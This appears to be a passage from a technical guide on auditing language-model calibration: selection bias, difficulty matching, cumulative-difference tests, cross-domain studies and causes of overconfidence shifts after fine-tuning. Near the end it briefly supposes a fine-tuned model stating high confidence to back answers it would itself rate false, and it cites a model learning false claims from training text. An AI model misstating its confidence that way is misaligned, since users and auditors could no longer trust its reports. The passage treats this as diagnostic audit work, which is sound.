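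Choosing questions by how the model's answers were graded distorts the measured gap more than choosing hard topics does. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It always gets 700 right, always gets 100 wrong and gets the other 200 right half the time, so it is 80% accurate and calibrated on the full set. An auditor keeps only the questions the model gets wrong in one run. There are about 200 of these, and about half are questions it sometimes gets right. In a second run, the model gets about 50 of the 200 right, so its accuracy on them is about 25% and its gap is about +55 points.

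*Humanity's Last Exam* deliberately applied a filter of this kind to find questions that the models of the time could not answer. A short-answer question went forward only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, so the benchmark excludes most of the attempts because the models did too well on them.

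When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% with a calibration error of 89 on a scale of 0 to 100, and o1 scored 8.0% with an error of 83. With accuracy so close to zero, calibration error mostly measures how high a model's stated confidence is. The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, but they argue that models should still recognise their uncertainty. That is fair to the extent that a question's content shows that it is unusually obscure. But among questions that look equally obscure, the filter kept the ones that models got wrong, so a model that was calibrated on all of them would look overconfident on the ones it kept.

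*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) raises a separate objection to treating this calibration error as a sign of hallucination. If two models always state 0% confidence, the one that invents every answer has no calibration error and the one that is always right has the maximum.

All reported scores were still below 30% in September 2025. In early 2026, Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the original text-only questions, with calibration errors of 56 and 40. Part of the fall in calibration error follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have a gap between confidence and accuracy of 87 points at GPT-4o's accuracy and 50 at Gemini 3 Pro's.

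Audits can introduce the same bias by accident. A slice made from user complaints, incident reports or an older model's mistakes is a collection of failures, so a model will tend to look more overconfident on it than on an ordinary benchmark, whatever the topic. To avoid this, the auditor can use the complaints to define the topic, then write new questions by a fixed rule and keep all of them. If the failures are the only questions available, the control should go through the same filter, with the same models and the same number of attempts. This makes the comparison fairer, but the two sets may still differ, because the filter may remove most of one topic and little of the other.

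### Questions on which two versions disagree

In a before-and-after audit, an auditor may want to look only at the questions that one version of a model gets right and another gets wrong. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) call these questions a knowledge contrast set in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They compared versions of three open models saved at different points in training, to test whether confidence changes when knowledge does.

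If a set contains only questions that exactly one of two model versions answered correctly, accuracy pooled over the two versions is always 50%. Suppose each version has an independent 80% chance of being right on every question and states 80% confidence. The first is right and the second wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions, and the reverse is true on another 16%. Within this 32%, each version is right half the time, so its stated confidence looks 30 points too high even though it is perfectly calibrated over all questions.

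Wang and colleagues correct for this by calculating how likely each answer is to be right, given that only one of them is. If the two versions state p₁ and p₂, the corrected confidence in the first answer is

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

For original confidences of 90% and 60%, the two products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The corrected confidences are 0.36/0.42 = 86% and 0.06/0.42 = 14%. The correction lowers the average confidence from 75% to 50%, which matches the pooled accuracy.

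This formula assumes that the two versions' errors are independent given their confidences, but a later version retains much of the earlier one's knowledge. If both are right on 58% of such questions instead of the 54% that independence implies, only the first is right on 32% and only the second on 2%, so the corrected confidence in the first answer should be 94% rather than 86%. Wang and colleagues argue that the formula needs only a weaker assumption, that the ratio of questions only the first version gets right to those only the second gets right is the same as under independence. They also fitted a correction to their data and got similar results.

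Their experiments also show how much question difficulty can contribute to a good AUROC. They reused an early version's confidence in its own answers as the confidence for later versions, without looking at the later answers. On the full sets of trivia questions, this copied confidence had an AUROC above 0.8, because questions that are hard for one version are usually hard for the next. On the contrast sets, its AUROC was exactly 0.5.

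An auditor should compute the change in the overconfidence gap on all questions. The contrast set is useful for the narrower check of whether the version that got a question right also stated the higher confidence. This check needs no correction, because the formula never changes which confidence is higher.

### Matching and stratifying by difficulty

To compare questions of equal difficulty, the auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the grades in the audit, and can get one from other models' results. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's difficulty as the share of reference models that get it wrong, excluding the model under study. With eight reference models, this measure had rank correlations of only 0.354 and 0.535 with human-based difficulty on two sets of competition mathematics. A pharmacist may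 therefore be a poor judge of which drug questions are hard for a model.

The auditor can select control questions that match the slice's difficulties, or can keep all the questions and compare the sets within strata, which are groups of similar difficulty. Suppose the model with the linear rule meets two kinds of question:

| Stratum | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Slice questions | Control questions |
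|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 points | 50 | 350 |
| Hard | 50% | 72.5% | +22.5 points | 350 | 50 |

These numbers give the original accuracies of 55% on the slice and 85% on the control, and the original 16.5-point difference between their gaps. Within each stratum, the slice and the control have the same gap. The auditor averages the differences within strata, weighted by the number of slice questions, and gets an adjusted difference of zero.

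Stratifying reduces precision when the two sets overlap little in difficulty. Here the estimate depends mostly on the control set's 50 hard questions, so the 95% interval for the difference widens from about ±6 points to ±13, and the audit could no longer reliably detect a 10-point effect. It is better to balance difficulty during collection, by searching for hard control questions before the main run. This is easier with a near control if it draws on the same kind of specialist knowledge.

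Other models' errors also don't capture everything that makes a question hard for the audited model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from a model's record of earlier attempts. The method's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of stated confidence, and 0.05 higher with question difficulty held constant. The paper attributes the remaining advantage to the model's own strengths and weaknesses, which another model's record doesn't show.

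The auditor can estimate how difficult each question is for the audited model from separate runs. For example, the auditor might ask each question ten times, use the share of wrong answers as the question's difficulty, and audit an eleventh answer. The comparison then tests whether the model states more confidence on slice questions than on control questions it is equally likely to get right. This takes eleven times as many calls as asking each question once.

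Bao and colleagues found signals of difficulty that are easier to obtain and also come from the model. The length of its solution and how much its answers changed when a problem was reworded each had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with difficulty, even among problems it had solved. But a topic can make answers longer for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so these signals are weaker grounds for matching.

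### Why the audit's own errors cannot be used for matching

An auditor might try to avoid those extra calls by matching on the grades already in the results file. Each set has 400 questions, and the control has 340 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Keeping all 60 wrong answers and 73 of the right ones chosen at random lowers the control's accuracy to 55%, the same as the slice's.

This makes the control look more overconfident than it is. If the model states about 88% confidence on every control question, the reduced set has a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 55%, so the gap is +33 points instead of +3. The slice, at +20, looks about 14 points less overconfident than the control. The false gap would be somewhat smaller if the model stated lower confidence on its wrong answers, but it wouldn't disappear unless confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

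The error is the same as filtering benchmark questions by whether a model failed them. Comparing confidence only on wrong answers is an extreme case, because accuracy is then zero in both sets and the gap between confidence and accuracy in each set equals its mean confidence.

### Regression and noisy measures of difficulty

If difficulty varies continuously, a regression can replace the strata. For each question, with stated confidence c and grade y, the auditor fits

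c − y = a + b × difficulty + δ × slice + noise

where "slice" is 1 for slice questions and 0 for control questions. The coefficient b plays the same role as the coefficients in the LifeEval study, and δ estimates the slice's extra overconfidence at equal difficulty. For the linear rule, with difficulty as the true chance of being wrong, a is −0.05, b is 0.55 and δ is zero.

The regression assumes that the gap rises linearly with difficulty, with the same slope in both sets. An interaction term (difficulty multiplied by slice) allows the slopes to differ, but the auditor must then specify the difficulty at which they are comparing the sets. If the hardest control question is easier than the easiest slice question, the estimate relies entirely on extrapolation.

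Noise in the difficulty measure also affects matching. With seven reference models, a question that similar models fail 40% of the time will often have a measured failure rate as low as 20% or as high as 60%. Suppose the auditor matches a slice question with a control question because both have a measured rate of 40%. Since the slice is harder overall, its question is more likely to have a true failure rate above 40%, while the control question is more likely to have one below 40%. The matched slice questions are therefore still harder, on average, than the matched control questions.

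If half of the variation in measured difficulty within each set is noise, the regression's estimate of b falls by half. The regression then attributes only half of the 16.5-point difference to difficulty and the other half, about 8 points, to δ, as if it were specific to the slice. More reference models or more repeated runs reduce the noise. The auditor can also check the matching by testing the matched questions on a new group of models. If the slice questions are harder for those models, the matching has failed.

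### Comparing accuracy at equal stated confidence

The auditor can also check, without measuring difficulty, whether slice answers are right less often than control answers with the same stated confidence. Under the linear rule, an answer given with 80% confidence has a two-in-three chance of being right on any topic, so this comparison would correctly find no difference.

Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, developed a way to compare accuracy at similar confidence without bins. For each answer in the slice, the method takes the grade minus the average grade of comparison answers with similar confidence, and it adds up these differences in order of increasing confidence. The auditor plots the running total, divided by the number of slice answers, against the share of the slice covered so far. The slope over any stretch of the graph is the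 average difference in accuracy there, so a flat stretch means no difference. In a simulated example with 5,000 members in the subgroup, the graph showed a narrow dip near a score of 0.25 that diagrams with ten bins had blurred.

The original method compares a subgroup with the whole population, which would include the slice itself. Tygert (2024), in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, covers comparing two separate groups directly, which suits a slice and a control better. For the fine-tuned model in the earlier worked example, with 200 slice and 400 control answers, the calculation is short because the model states only three values:

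| Stated confidence | Slice accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference | Share of slice | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | −10 points | 30% | −3 points |
| 95% | 75% | 90% | −15 points | 60% | −12 points |

In the final total, slice answers were right 12 percentage points less often than control answers with the same stated confidence. The 95% interval, which allows for chance variation in both sets, runs from about −19 to −5 points. The same calculation gives a 5-point deficit before fine-tuning, so the deficit grew by 7 points. This is close to the 8-point difference-in-differences in the overconfidence gap.

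Two statistics summarise the graph. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the running total's greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is its highest value minus its lowest, including the starting value of zero. Both are 12 points here. They differ when the slice does worse at some confidence levels and better at others. The final total can then be near zero, while the Kuiper statistic still gives the largest total difference over any one range of confidence.

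*Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2023) explains how to turn these statistics into p-values. If there is no real difference, the graph is a random walk, so the auditor divides the Kuiper statistic by the expected size of the random movement and compares the result with the known range of such walks. Earlier versions of the method ordered tied scores randomly. The 2023 paper gives a non-random alternative, which is useful for stated confidence because models repeat a few round numbers. With only three values, though, the table above is as informative as the graph.

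Questions answered with the same stated confidence can still differ in difficulty. Suppose a model states 95% on 70% of its right answers and on 50% of its wrong ones, and states 80% on the rest, whatever the topic. On a control set with 85% accuracy, 89% of the answers at 95% are right. On a slice with 55% accuracy, only 63% are. This 26-point difference arises because the slice has more wrong answers, not because the model assigns confidence differently there. Comparing answers at the same stated confidence removes the effect of difficulty only as far as the model's confidence already reflects difficulty.

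### When not to adjust for difficulty

That 26-point difference still matters to anyone who relies on the model. A pharmacist who reads "95%" and acts on a wrong answer faces the same consequences whether or not the question was hard. If the audit is meant to test whether users can trust stated confidence on drug interactions as much as on side effects, the unadjusted gap is the right measure. Adjusting for difficulty would hide part of the risk, since the model may be overconfident on drug interactions partly because they are hard.

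Adjusting for difficulty helps the auditor find the cause of the overconfidence and choose a repair. If one rule explains the gaps on both sets, a single correction to the model's confidence can fix them. With the linear rule, subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.45 turns the slice's 74.75% into 55% and the control's 88.25% into 85%. If the slice is still more overconfident at equal difficulty, a general correction will leave an error on the slice, and the auditor has reason to look for a cause specific to the topic or its training data.

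In a before-and-after audit, any adjustment for difficulty should use difficulty measured before the change. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge of drug interactions, making those questions harder for it. Adjusting for difficulty measured afterwards would hide some of that damage.

The auditor should specify the main comparison in the registered plan. For the drug-interaction audit, this is the unadjusted difference, because the auditor suspects that the model is more overconfident on this topic, whatever the reason. If that difference is 12 points and falls to 3 after adjusting for difficulty, the auditor should report that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 12 points larger for users asking about drug interactions than on the control set, and that difficulty appears to account for about 9 of those points.

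## What published comparisons across domains and training have found

Published comparisons rarely pair a domain slice with a matched control. Most compare existing question sets or test one set before and after training, and several measure discrimination or ECE instead of the overconfidence gap. They still give an auditor some idea of how much domains normally differ and how fine-tuning tends to affect confidence.

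### Six groups of exam subjects

For the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, which had the parser error described earlier, Cacioli sorted MMLU's subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each. The corrected data contain 46,157 answers from 33 models, which were not prompted to reason before answering.

| Group | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
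| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first in all 500 resamples of the questions. After a Holm correction for 15 comparisons, its lead over factual recall was no longer significant, but its lead over each of the other four groups remained significant. No other pair of groups differed significantly.

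This ordering is an average over models and is a poor guide to any one of them. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves and computed its six-group profile on each, the median correlation between the two profiles was only 0.16. Good models make few mistakes, and the median model made just 20 per group. By the rule of thumb given earlier, each AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.065, so chance can easily reorder one model's groups. Some gaps are too large to attribute easily to chance, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

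A model's AUROC on one subject predicted its AUROC on another equally weakly whether or not the two subjects were in the same group (a mean correlation of 0.173 in both cases), so "applied" may not describe what makes confidence more informative on the applied questions. The method of asking also matters. Cacioli had separately tested 20 of the models by asking whether they would keep or withdraw each answer, and AUROC on that test had a rank correlation of zero with AUROC on MMLU.

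These results don't measure calibration error. Mean accuracy across the six groups ranged from 82.8% on applied questions to 92.2% on humanities. If the models stated the same average confidence in both, their overconfidence gap would be about 9 points larger on applied questions, even though that is where their confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli has released every answer with its confidence, so anyone can compute the actual gaps.

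### Two ways for a newer model to improve

AUROC can rise between model generations because the newer model gives its mistakes lower confidence, or because it no longer makes the confident mistakes that lowered the older model's score. To separate these two causes, Cacioli took the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and examined the newer model's responses to them.

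| Models | AUROC | Confident errors by older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |

Gemma's improvement came mainly from greater knowledge. Gemma 4's mean confidence was 90.8% on the 32 questions that it got wrong and its predecessor had got right. Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer of its predecessor's errors, but its confidence in the remaining errors fell, which Cacioli calls a monitoring gain. Because the comparison selects high-confidence errors, some decline is likely on any second measurement, but confidence did not decline from Opus 4.5 to 4.7 under the same selection rule.

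The gain is still limited. Opus 4.5's confidence also fell by 7.8 points on questions it had previously got wrong but now got right, and it was slightly less confident in those answers (77.9%) than in the ones that were still wrong (81.2%). It had apparently learned that these questions were risky, but not which of its answers to them were wrong.

Small changes in AUROC between versions call for particular caution. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 three months later with the same prompt, its AUROC on the same 598 questions rose from 0.697 to 0.759, although 98.5% of the grades agreed.

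### Four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose their categories to provoke different kinds of error. ConfidenceBench has 50 private questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a street kiosk on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

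Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. A calibrated model that always states 70% would also do worse than this baseline, with a score of 0.21.

Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions, while Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, either because the options contained clues or because the guesses were lucky.

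The categories differ in task, difficulty and source of knowledge, so none of them is a control for another. They are also small. With 50 questions, a category's gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, and asking the same 50 questions three times doesn't make up for the small sample.

### Law and engineering in MMLU-Pro

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 7,870 questions from nine subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They asked each question ten times with reasoning, then took the most common answer and the median stated confidence. The results below are for the first of five wordings. The last column adds accuracy and ECE to give an upper limit on mean confidence, since mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than ECE.

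| Subject | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.5% | 0.135 | 94% |
| Economics | 74.6% | 0.115 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 73.7% | 0.204 | 94% |
| Psychology | 73.2% | 0.193 | 93% |
| Computer science | 67.0% | 0.265 | 94% |
| Physics | 62.7% | 0.288 | 92% |
| History | 58.7% | 0.279 | 87% |
| Engineering | 39.0% | 0.492 | 88% |
| Law | 38.8% | 0.472 | 86% |

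Law and engineering stand out, and Zong and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that calibration gets worse when the domain changes. Difficulty is a simpler explanation. If the model was overconfident at every level, the last column gives its mean confidence, which is only 8 points lower for law than for biology, while accuracy is 42 points lower. Michael and colleagues also found that several models' confidence changed too little when they varied difficulty alone.

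Across the nine subjects, ECE and the error rate have a correlation of 0.98. This is partly arithmetic, since both depend on accuracy, but it leaves little of the variation in ECE for subject matter to explain. A straight line fitted to ECE against error rate predicts the ECE for law and engineering almost exactly. Economics is the outlier, with an ECE about 6 points lower than the line predicts.

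Law's ECE stayed between 0.436 and 0.473 across all five wordings, but it depended on the confidence signal. With token confidence and the first wording, ECE was 0.255 for law and 0.454 for history, so history would have looked like the problem subject.

Large differences between models and question sets have persisted since GPT-4o mini's release in 2024. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports stated confidence for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on MMLU-Pro and on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. All eight were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, by up to 59.6 points. Sonnet 5's gap of 10.1 points was close to its ECE of 0.108, so it was overconfident at nearly every level of stated confidence.

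### Averaging over domains instead of pooling

One remedy for errors that cancel in a pooled figure is macro-averaging, which means computing ECE separately in each of K domains and then taking the plain average:

macro-ECE = (ECE₁ + ECE₂ + … + ECE_K)/K

It also stops the largest domain from dominating the result.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a small model that picks one of the options a caller supplies and returns a probability for each. On 1,065 synthetic questions, pooled ECE was 0.073, which looks acceptable, but the average over four groups, defined by question type and number of options, was 0.143 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.184). On 270 questions with twelve options, the model's mean confidence was 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%. On 681 questions with three to five options, it was underconfident by 5 points.

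A single correction to all the probabilities raised pooled ECE to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. A separate correction for each group halved the macro-average ECE, to 0.073. These figures measure a classifier's own probabilities on questions that a language model wrote and labelled, not stated confidence, though errors in stated confidence can cancel across groups in the same way.

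Khan and Misri's data also show a drawback of macro-averaging. One of their four groups had only 25 questions, and in their simulations a perfectly calibrated model could get an ECE of up to about 0.20 on a group that small by chance alone. That group counts for a quarter of the average. Small domains therefore push macro-ECE up, so an auditor should either set a minimum domain size or collect the same number of questions from each domain. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers in their study of questions with several right answers, with 2,000 questions in each of six domains, and reported averages over the domains.

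The rule against defining a group by the grade applies to these domains too. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, reports a pooled ECE of 0.368 for the token confidence of Llama-3.1-8B. The ECE is 0.030 on items whose correct label is harmful and 0.730 on items whose correct label is harmless. This model flags too much, so it gets most harmful items right and makes most of its errors on harmless ones. Splitting by the correct label therefore comes close to splitting by the grade.

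Pooling questions hides more miscalibration in some cases than in others. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a search across twelve language models and four benchmarks for regions of similar questions where confidence is too high or too low. Some combinations of model and benchmark had pronounced regions of overconfidence and underconfidence despite a good overall calibration curve. In others, the error was about the same everywhere, so pooling hid little.

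If the control set in a slice comparison covers several subjects, the auditor should compute the gap for each subject and average those gaps, so that the result doesn't depend on which subject supplied the most questions. Positive and negative gaps can still cancel in that average, so the report should also list each subject's gap.

### Training a model to state its confidence

The closest approach to a trained slice with an untrained control is in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. The researchers sampled each training question repeatedly and recorded how often the most common answer came up. They then looked up how accurate answers with that level of agreement had been. If answers given eight times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the model learned to state about 60% for them. The training used three question sets,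 and the tests added three others on misconceptions, medicine and law. For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE changed as follows:

| Question set | In training? | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 | 0.18 |
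| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On average, ECE fell by 0.53 on the trained sets and by 0.03 on the new ones. Comparing these drops directly exaggerates the contrast, because the new sets started at an average of 0.22 and had less room to fall. Training removed about 90% of the error on the trained sets and 15% on the new ones, so most of the benefit did not carry over. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from changes in stated confidence.

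The overall reduction on the new sets has a 95% interval that only just excludes zero, and it combines two improvements with a clear deterioration on TruthfulQA. A plausible reason for the deterioration is that the model had learned to lower its confidence a great deal, and TruthfulQA was the one set where its confidence had not been far off. The signed gap would show whether it became underconfident there. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) offers some support using a different method, fitting a correction to one dataset's confidences and applying it to another's. When the two datasets had similar overconfidence gaps, this correction worked nearly as well as one fitted to the second dataset. It tended to do worse by comparison when the gaps differed more.

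The GPT-4.1-mini study also tested whether training carried over to another way of expressing confidence. In this task, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task did not help with the other. Training on both lowered ECE on the three new sets by a further 0.04 (interval 0.02 to 0.05). Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence improved similarly, but its choices between questions were slightly worse than after training on those choices alone.

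This design has two weaknesses as a slice comparison. The researchers did not match the trained and new sets for difficulty or format, and they give an interval for each group's change but not for the difference between the changes. The training also targeted calibration directly, whereas auditors more often worry about models trained for another purpose.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which raised its accuracy on that material from 53.5% to 83.5%. They then asked for its confidence on TruthfulQA, an unrelated benchmark. Its Brier score there rose by 14.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and its accuracy fell by 13.9 points.

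Much of that rise may come from the drop in accuracy. If a model always states 90% confidence, the squared error on an answer rises from 0.01 to 0.81 when the answer changes from right to wrong. A 13.9-point drop in accuracy would therefore add about 11 points to the Brier score even if the model's stated confidence stayed the same.

The paper's proposed method takes smaller training steps when the model's error on the current examples is large. With it, the model learned the new facts just as well and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. By the same calculation, lost accuracy accounts for about 2 of those points. The rest must come from the stated confidence, which had become either too high or less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

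The researchers measured calibration on an untrained set but not on the invented authors in the training data, so this experiment cannot show whether the damage was greater or smaller on the trained material. The calibration results also come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, without intervals.

The length of training also matters, at least for token confidence and agreement between samples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 confidence scores in six models on translation, reading comprehension and school arithmetic, before and after fine-tuning. It measures how well each score ranks answers by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. The paper concludes that the direction of change is unpredictable.

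That even split is probably an artefact. The 12 scores include average token probability and average token entropy, and high entropy means low confidence. Their changes are nearly equal and opposite in all 18 combinations of model and task, such as +0.209 and −0.208, as would happen if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence. Other scores also split by whether a high value means high or low confidence. Average token probability ranked answers better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were on arithmetic.

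The evidence that training settings matter doesn't depend on the sign. The ranking score could move by 0.29 from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Changing the number of training examples between 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and in 13 when the number of training steps stayed fixed. So an audit of one saved version of a fine-tuned model may not describe a version saved an epoch later.

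### A medical model and its general counterpart

One might expect fine-tuning on a domain to improve a model's confidence there. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version adapted to medicine, on terms from patient records. The models picked a term's definition from five options (1,495 questions) and judged whether a term counted as jargon (2,990 questions).

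The medical model was less accurate than the general model on both definitions (74.1% against 76.1%) and jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). It was also more overconfident on both, judging by the probabilities of the option letters. The two models gave different answers to 565 of the jargon questions. The medical model was wrong on 368 of these, and in all but one of those errors it had called an ordinary word jargon. Its average margin on those errors corresponds to a probability of about 95%, compared with 84% for the general model's errors.

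The medical model's main fault on this task was a strong tendency to output "jargon", which is a narrower problem than overconfidence about medicine. Its accuracy was also barely above the 50% expected by chance. Keng and Sun did not measure either model's calibration outside medicine, so the medical model might be more overconfident in every domain. They note that UltraMedical's training data and procedure may explain the difference, and that their attempts to train a controlled version did not produce a usable model.

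By contrast, *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) found that most of the small classifiers trained for the task had an ECE of about 0.03, while general language models ranged from 0.085 for Qwen3-32B to 0.185 for Gemma3-27B. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the exact decision they had to make, and their architecture is different. The result shows that training on a task can go with good calibration on it, which doesn't contradict a finding about general medical text.

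### Where the findings agree

The studies differ in what they measured and what they compared:

| Study | Signal and measure | Comparison | Difficulty matched? | Interval on the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli | Stated; AUROC | Six subject groups | No | Yes, averaged over models |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Stated; gap and Brier score | Four categories | No | No |
| Zong and colleagues | Stated and token; ECE | Nine subjects | No | No |
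| *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* | Stated; ECE and AUROC | Trained and new sets, before and after | No | Only for each group's change |
| Prashant and colleagues | Stated; Brier score | One untrained set, before and after | Same questions | No |
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Token and sampling; ranking | Test sets for the trained tasks, before and after | Same questions | Significance tests |
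| Keng and Sun | Token; ECE | Two models on medical terms | Same questions | Only for accuracy |

The best-supported finding is that overconfidence varies widely between question sets. This variation appears in the stated confidence of models from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 5. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also reports it, finding overconfidence on every dataset but in very different amounts. An auditor who compares two ready-made sets should expect their overconfidence to differ by several points even without a special cause. The subject comparisons give no good evidence that a topic has an effect beyond its difficulty, mostly because nobody designed them to look for one.

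Several studies also found that fine-tuning can change confidence, even on questions unrelated to the training, but they differ on the direction of the change and use different signals of confidence. The ordering of subject groups, the two routes to a higher AUROC, the failure to carry over between confidence tasks and the rise in Brier score on TruthfulQA each come from a single study.

None of the seven studies combines ordinary fine-tuning on a domain with measurements of stated confidence on both that domain and an untrained control. Prashant and colleagues had already set aside multiple-choice questions about the invented authors to test what the model had learned, and only needed to ask for a confidence with each answer, before and after training.

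## What can cause a shift in the gap

If fine-tuning raises the gap more on the slice than on the control, and the interval for the difference excludes zero, the auditor knows that stated confidence and accuracy have diverged on the slice, but not why. At least five different changes in a model could produce this result, and they need different fixes. For example, lowering the confidence scores would correct a change of tone, but a model that has learned wrong facts about drugs would keep repeating them.

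### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

The model may have lost knowledge while its stated confidence stayed the same. A model that no longer knows an answer tends to spread its probability over several options, so its token confidence should fall. AUROC should fall too, whereas it rose for the newer Gemma model because that model knew more. When the auditor repeats the question, the model will often give a different wrong answer.

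The gap may also shift because the model has picked up a more assured style. Training on texts with a firm, expert tone may teach it to state higher confidence without changing its answers. Stated confidence then rises on right and wrong answers alike, while accuracy and token confidence stay the same.

A change in how the model responds to the confidence prompt produces the same pattern in the main run. The auditor can detect it by keeping the answers fixed and rewording the request, because the rise should appear with some wordings and not others. Rewording can also affect AUROC. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, two rewordings lowered Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909, while one of them raised DeepSeek Flash's from 0.920 to 0.944. Each model made few errors, so these shifts could be chance.

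The model may also have learned false content as true, in which case it repeats the same wrong answer across samples and wordings, with high token confidence. A model can learn false claims even if it is able to recognise doubtful material. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model adopted false claims from texts it had rated as probably machine-written before it trained on them.

Finally, the model may give answers that it would rate as false. If it rates the answer's truth when asked for its confidence, it will state a low number, so confidence falls along with accuracy and the gap hardly changes. The gap grows only if the model states a high number to support the false answer. In that case, asking for a new rating in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, should lower the number.

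| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | AUROC | Token confidence | Re-rating in a fresh context | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge lost, confidence unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Falls | Still high | Repeat each question ten times and see whether the errors vary |
| More assured style | Unchanged | Rises | Little change, unless answers pile up near 100% | Unchanged | Still high | Have the original model rate the same answers |
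| Changed response to the confidence prompt | Unchanged | Rises with some wordings | Can move either way | Unchanged | Depends on the wording | Reword the request, including as the chance of being wrong |
| False content learned as true | Falls | Unchanged or rises | Falls | High on the wrong answers | Still high | Look for repeated wrong answers, then for the same claims in the training data |
| Answers the model rates as false | Falls | Low or high, depending on how the model takes the request | Varies | Varies | Low | Ask separately how likely the answer is to be true and how firmly the model would defend it |

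Each row gives the pattern that one explanation would produce alone, but fine-tuning can cause several of these changes at once. It helps to separate a change in how the model rates answers from a change in the answers themselves. For this, the fine-tuned model rates the original model's answers as well as its own:

change in confidence = (new model's rating of old answers − old model's rating of old answers) + (new model's rating of new answers − new model's rating of old answers)

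Suppose the original model rates its own answers 82% likely to be correct on average, and the fine-tuned model rates the original model's answers at 86% and its own at 87%. Four points of the five-point rise come from a change in how the model rates answers, and one comes from a change in the answers themselves. Each rating should come from a second call with the answer in the user's message, so that the ownership effect doesn't favour either set of answers.

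### Belief and commitment

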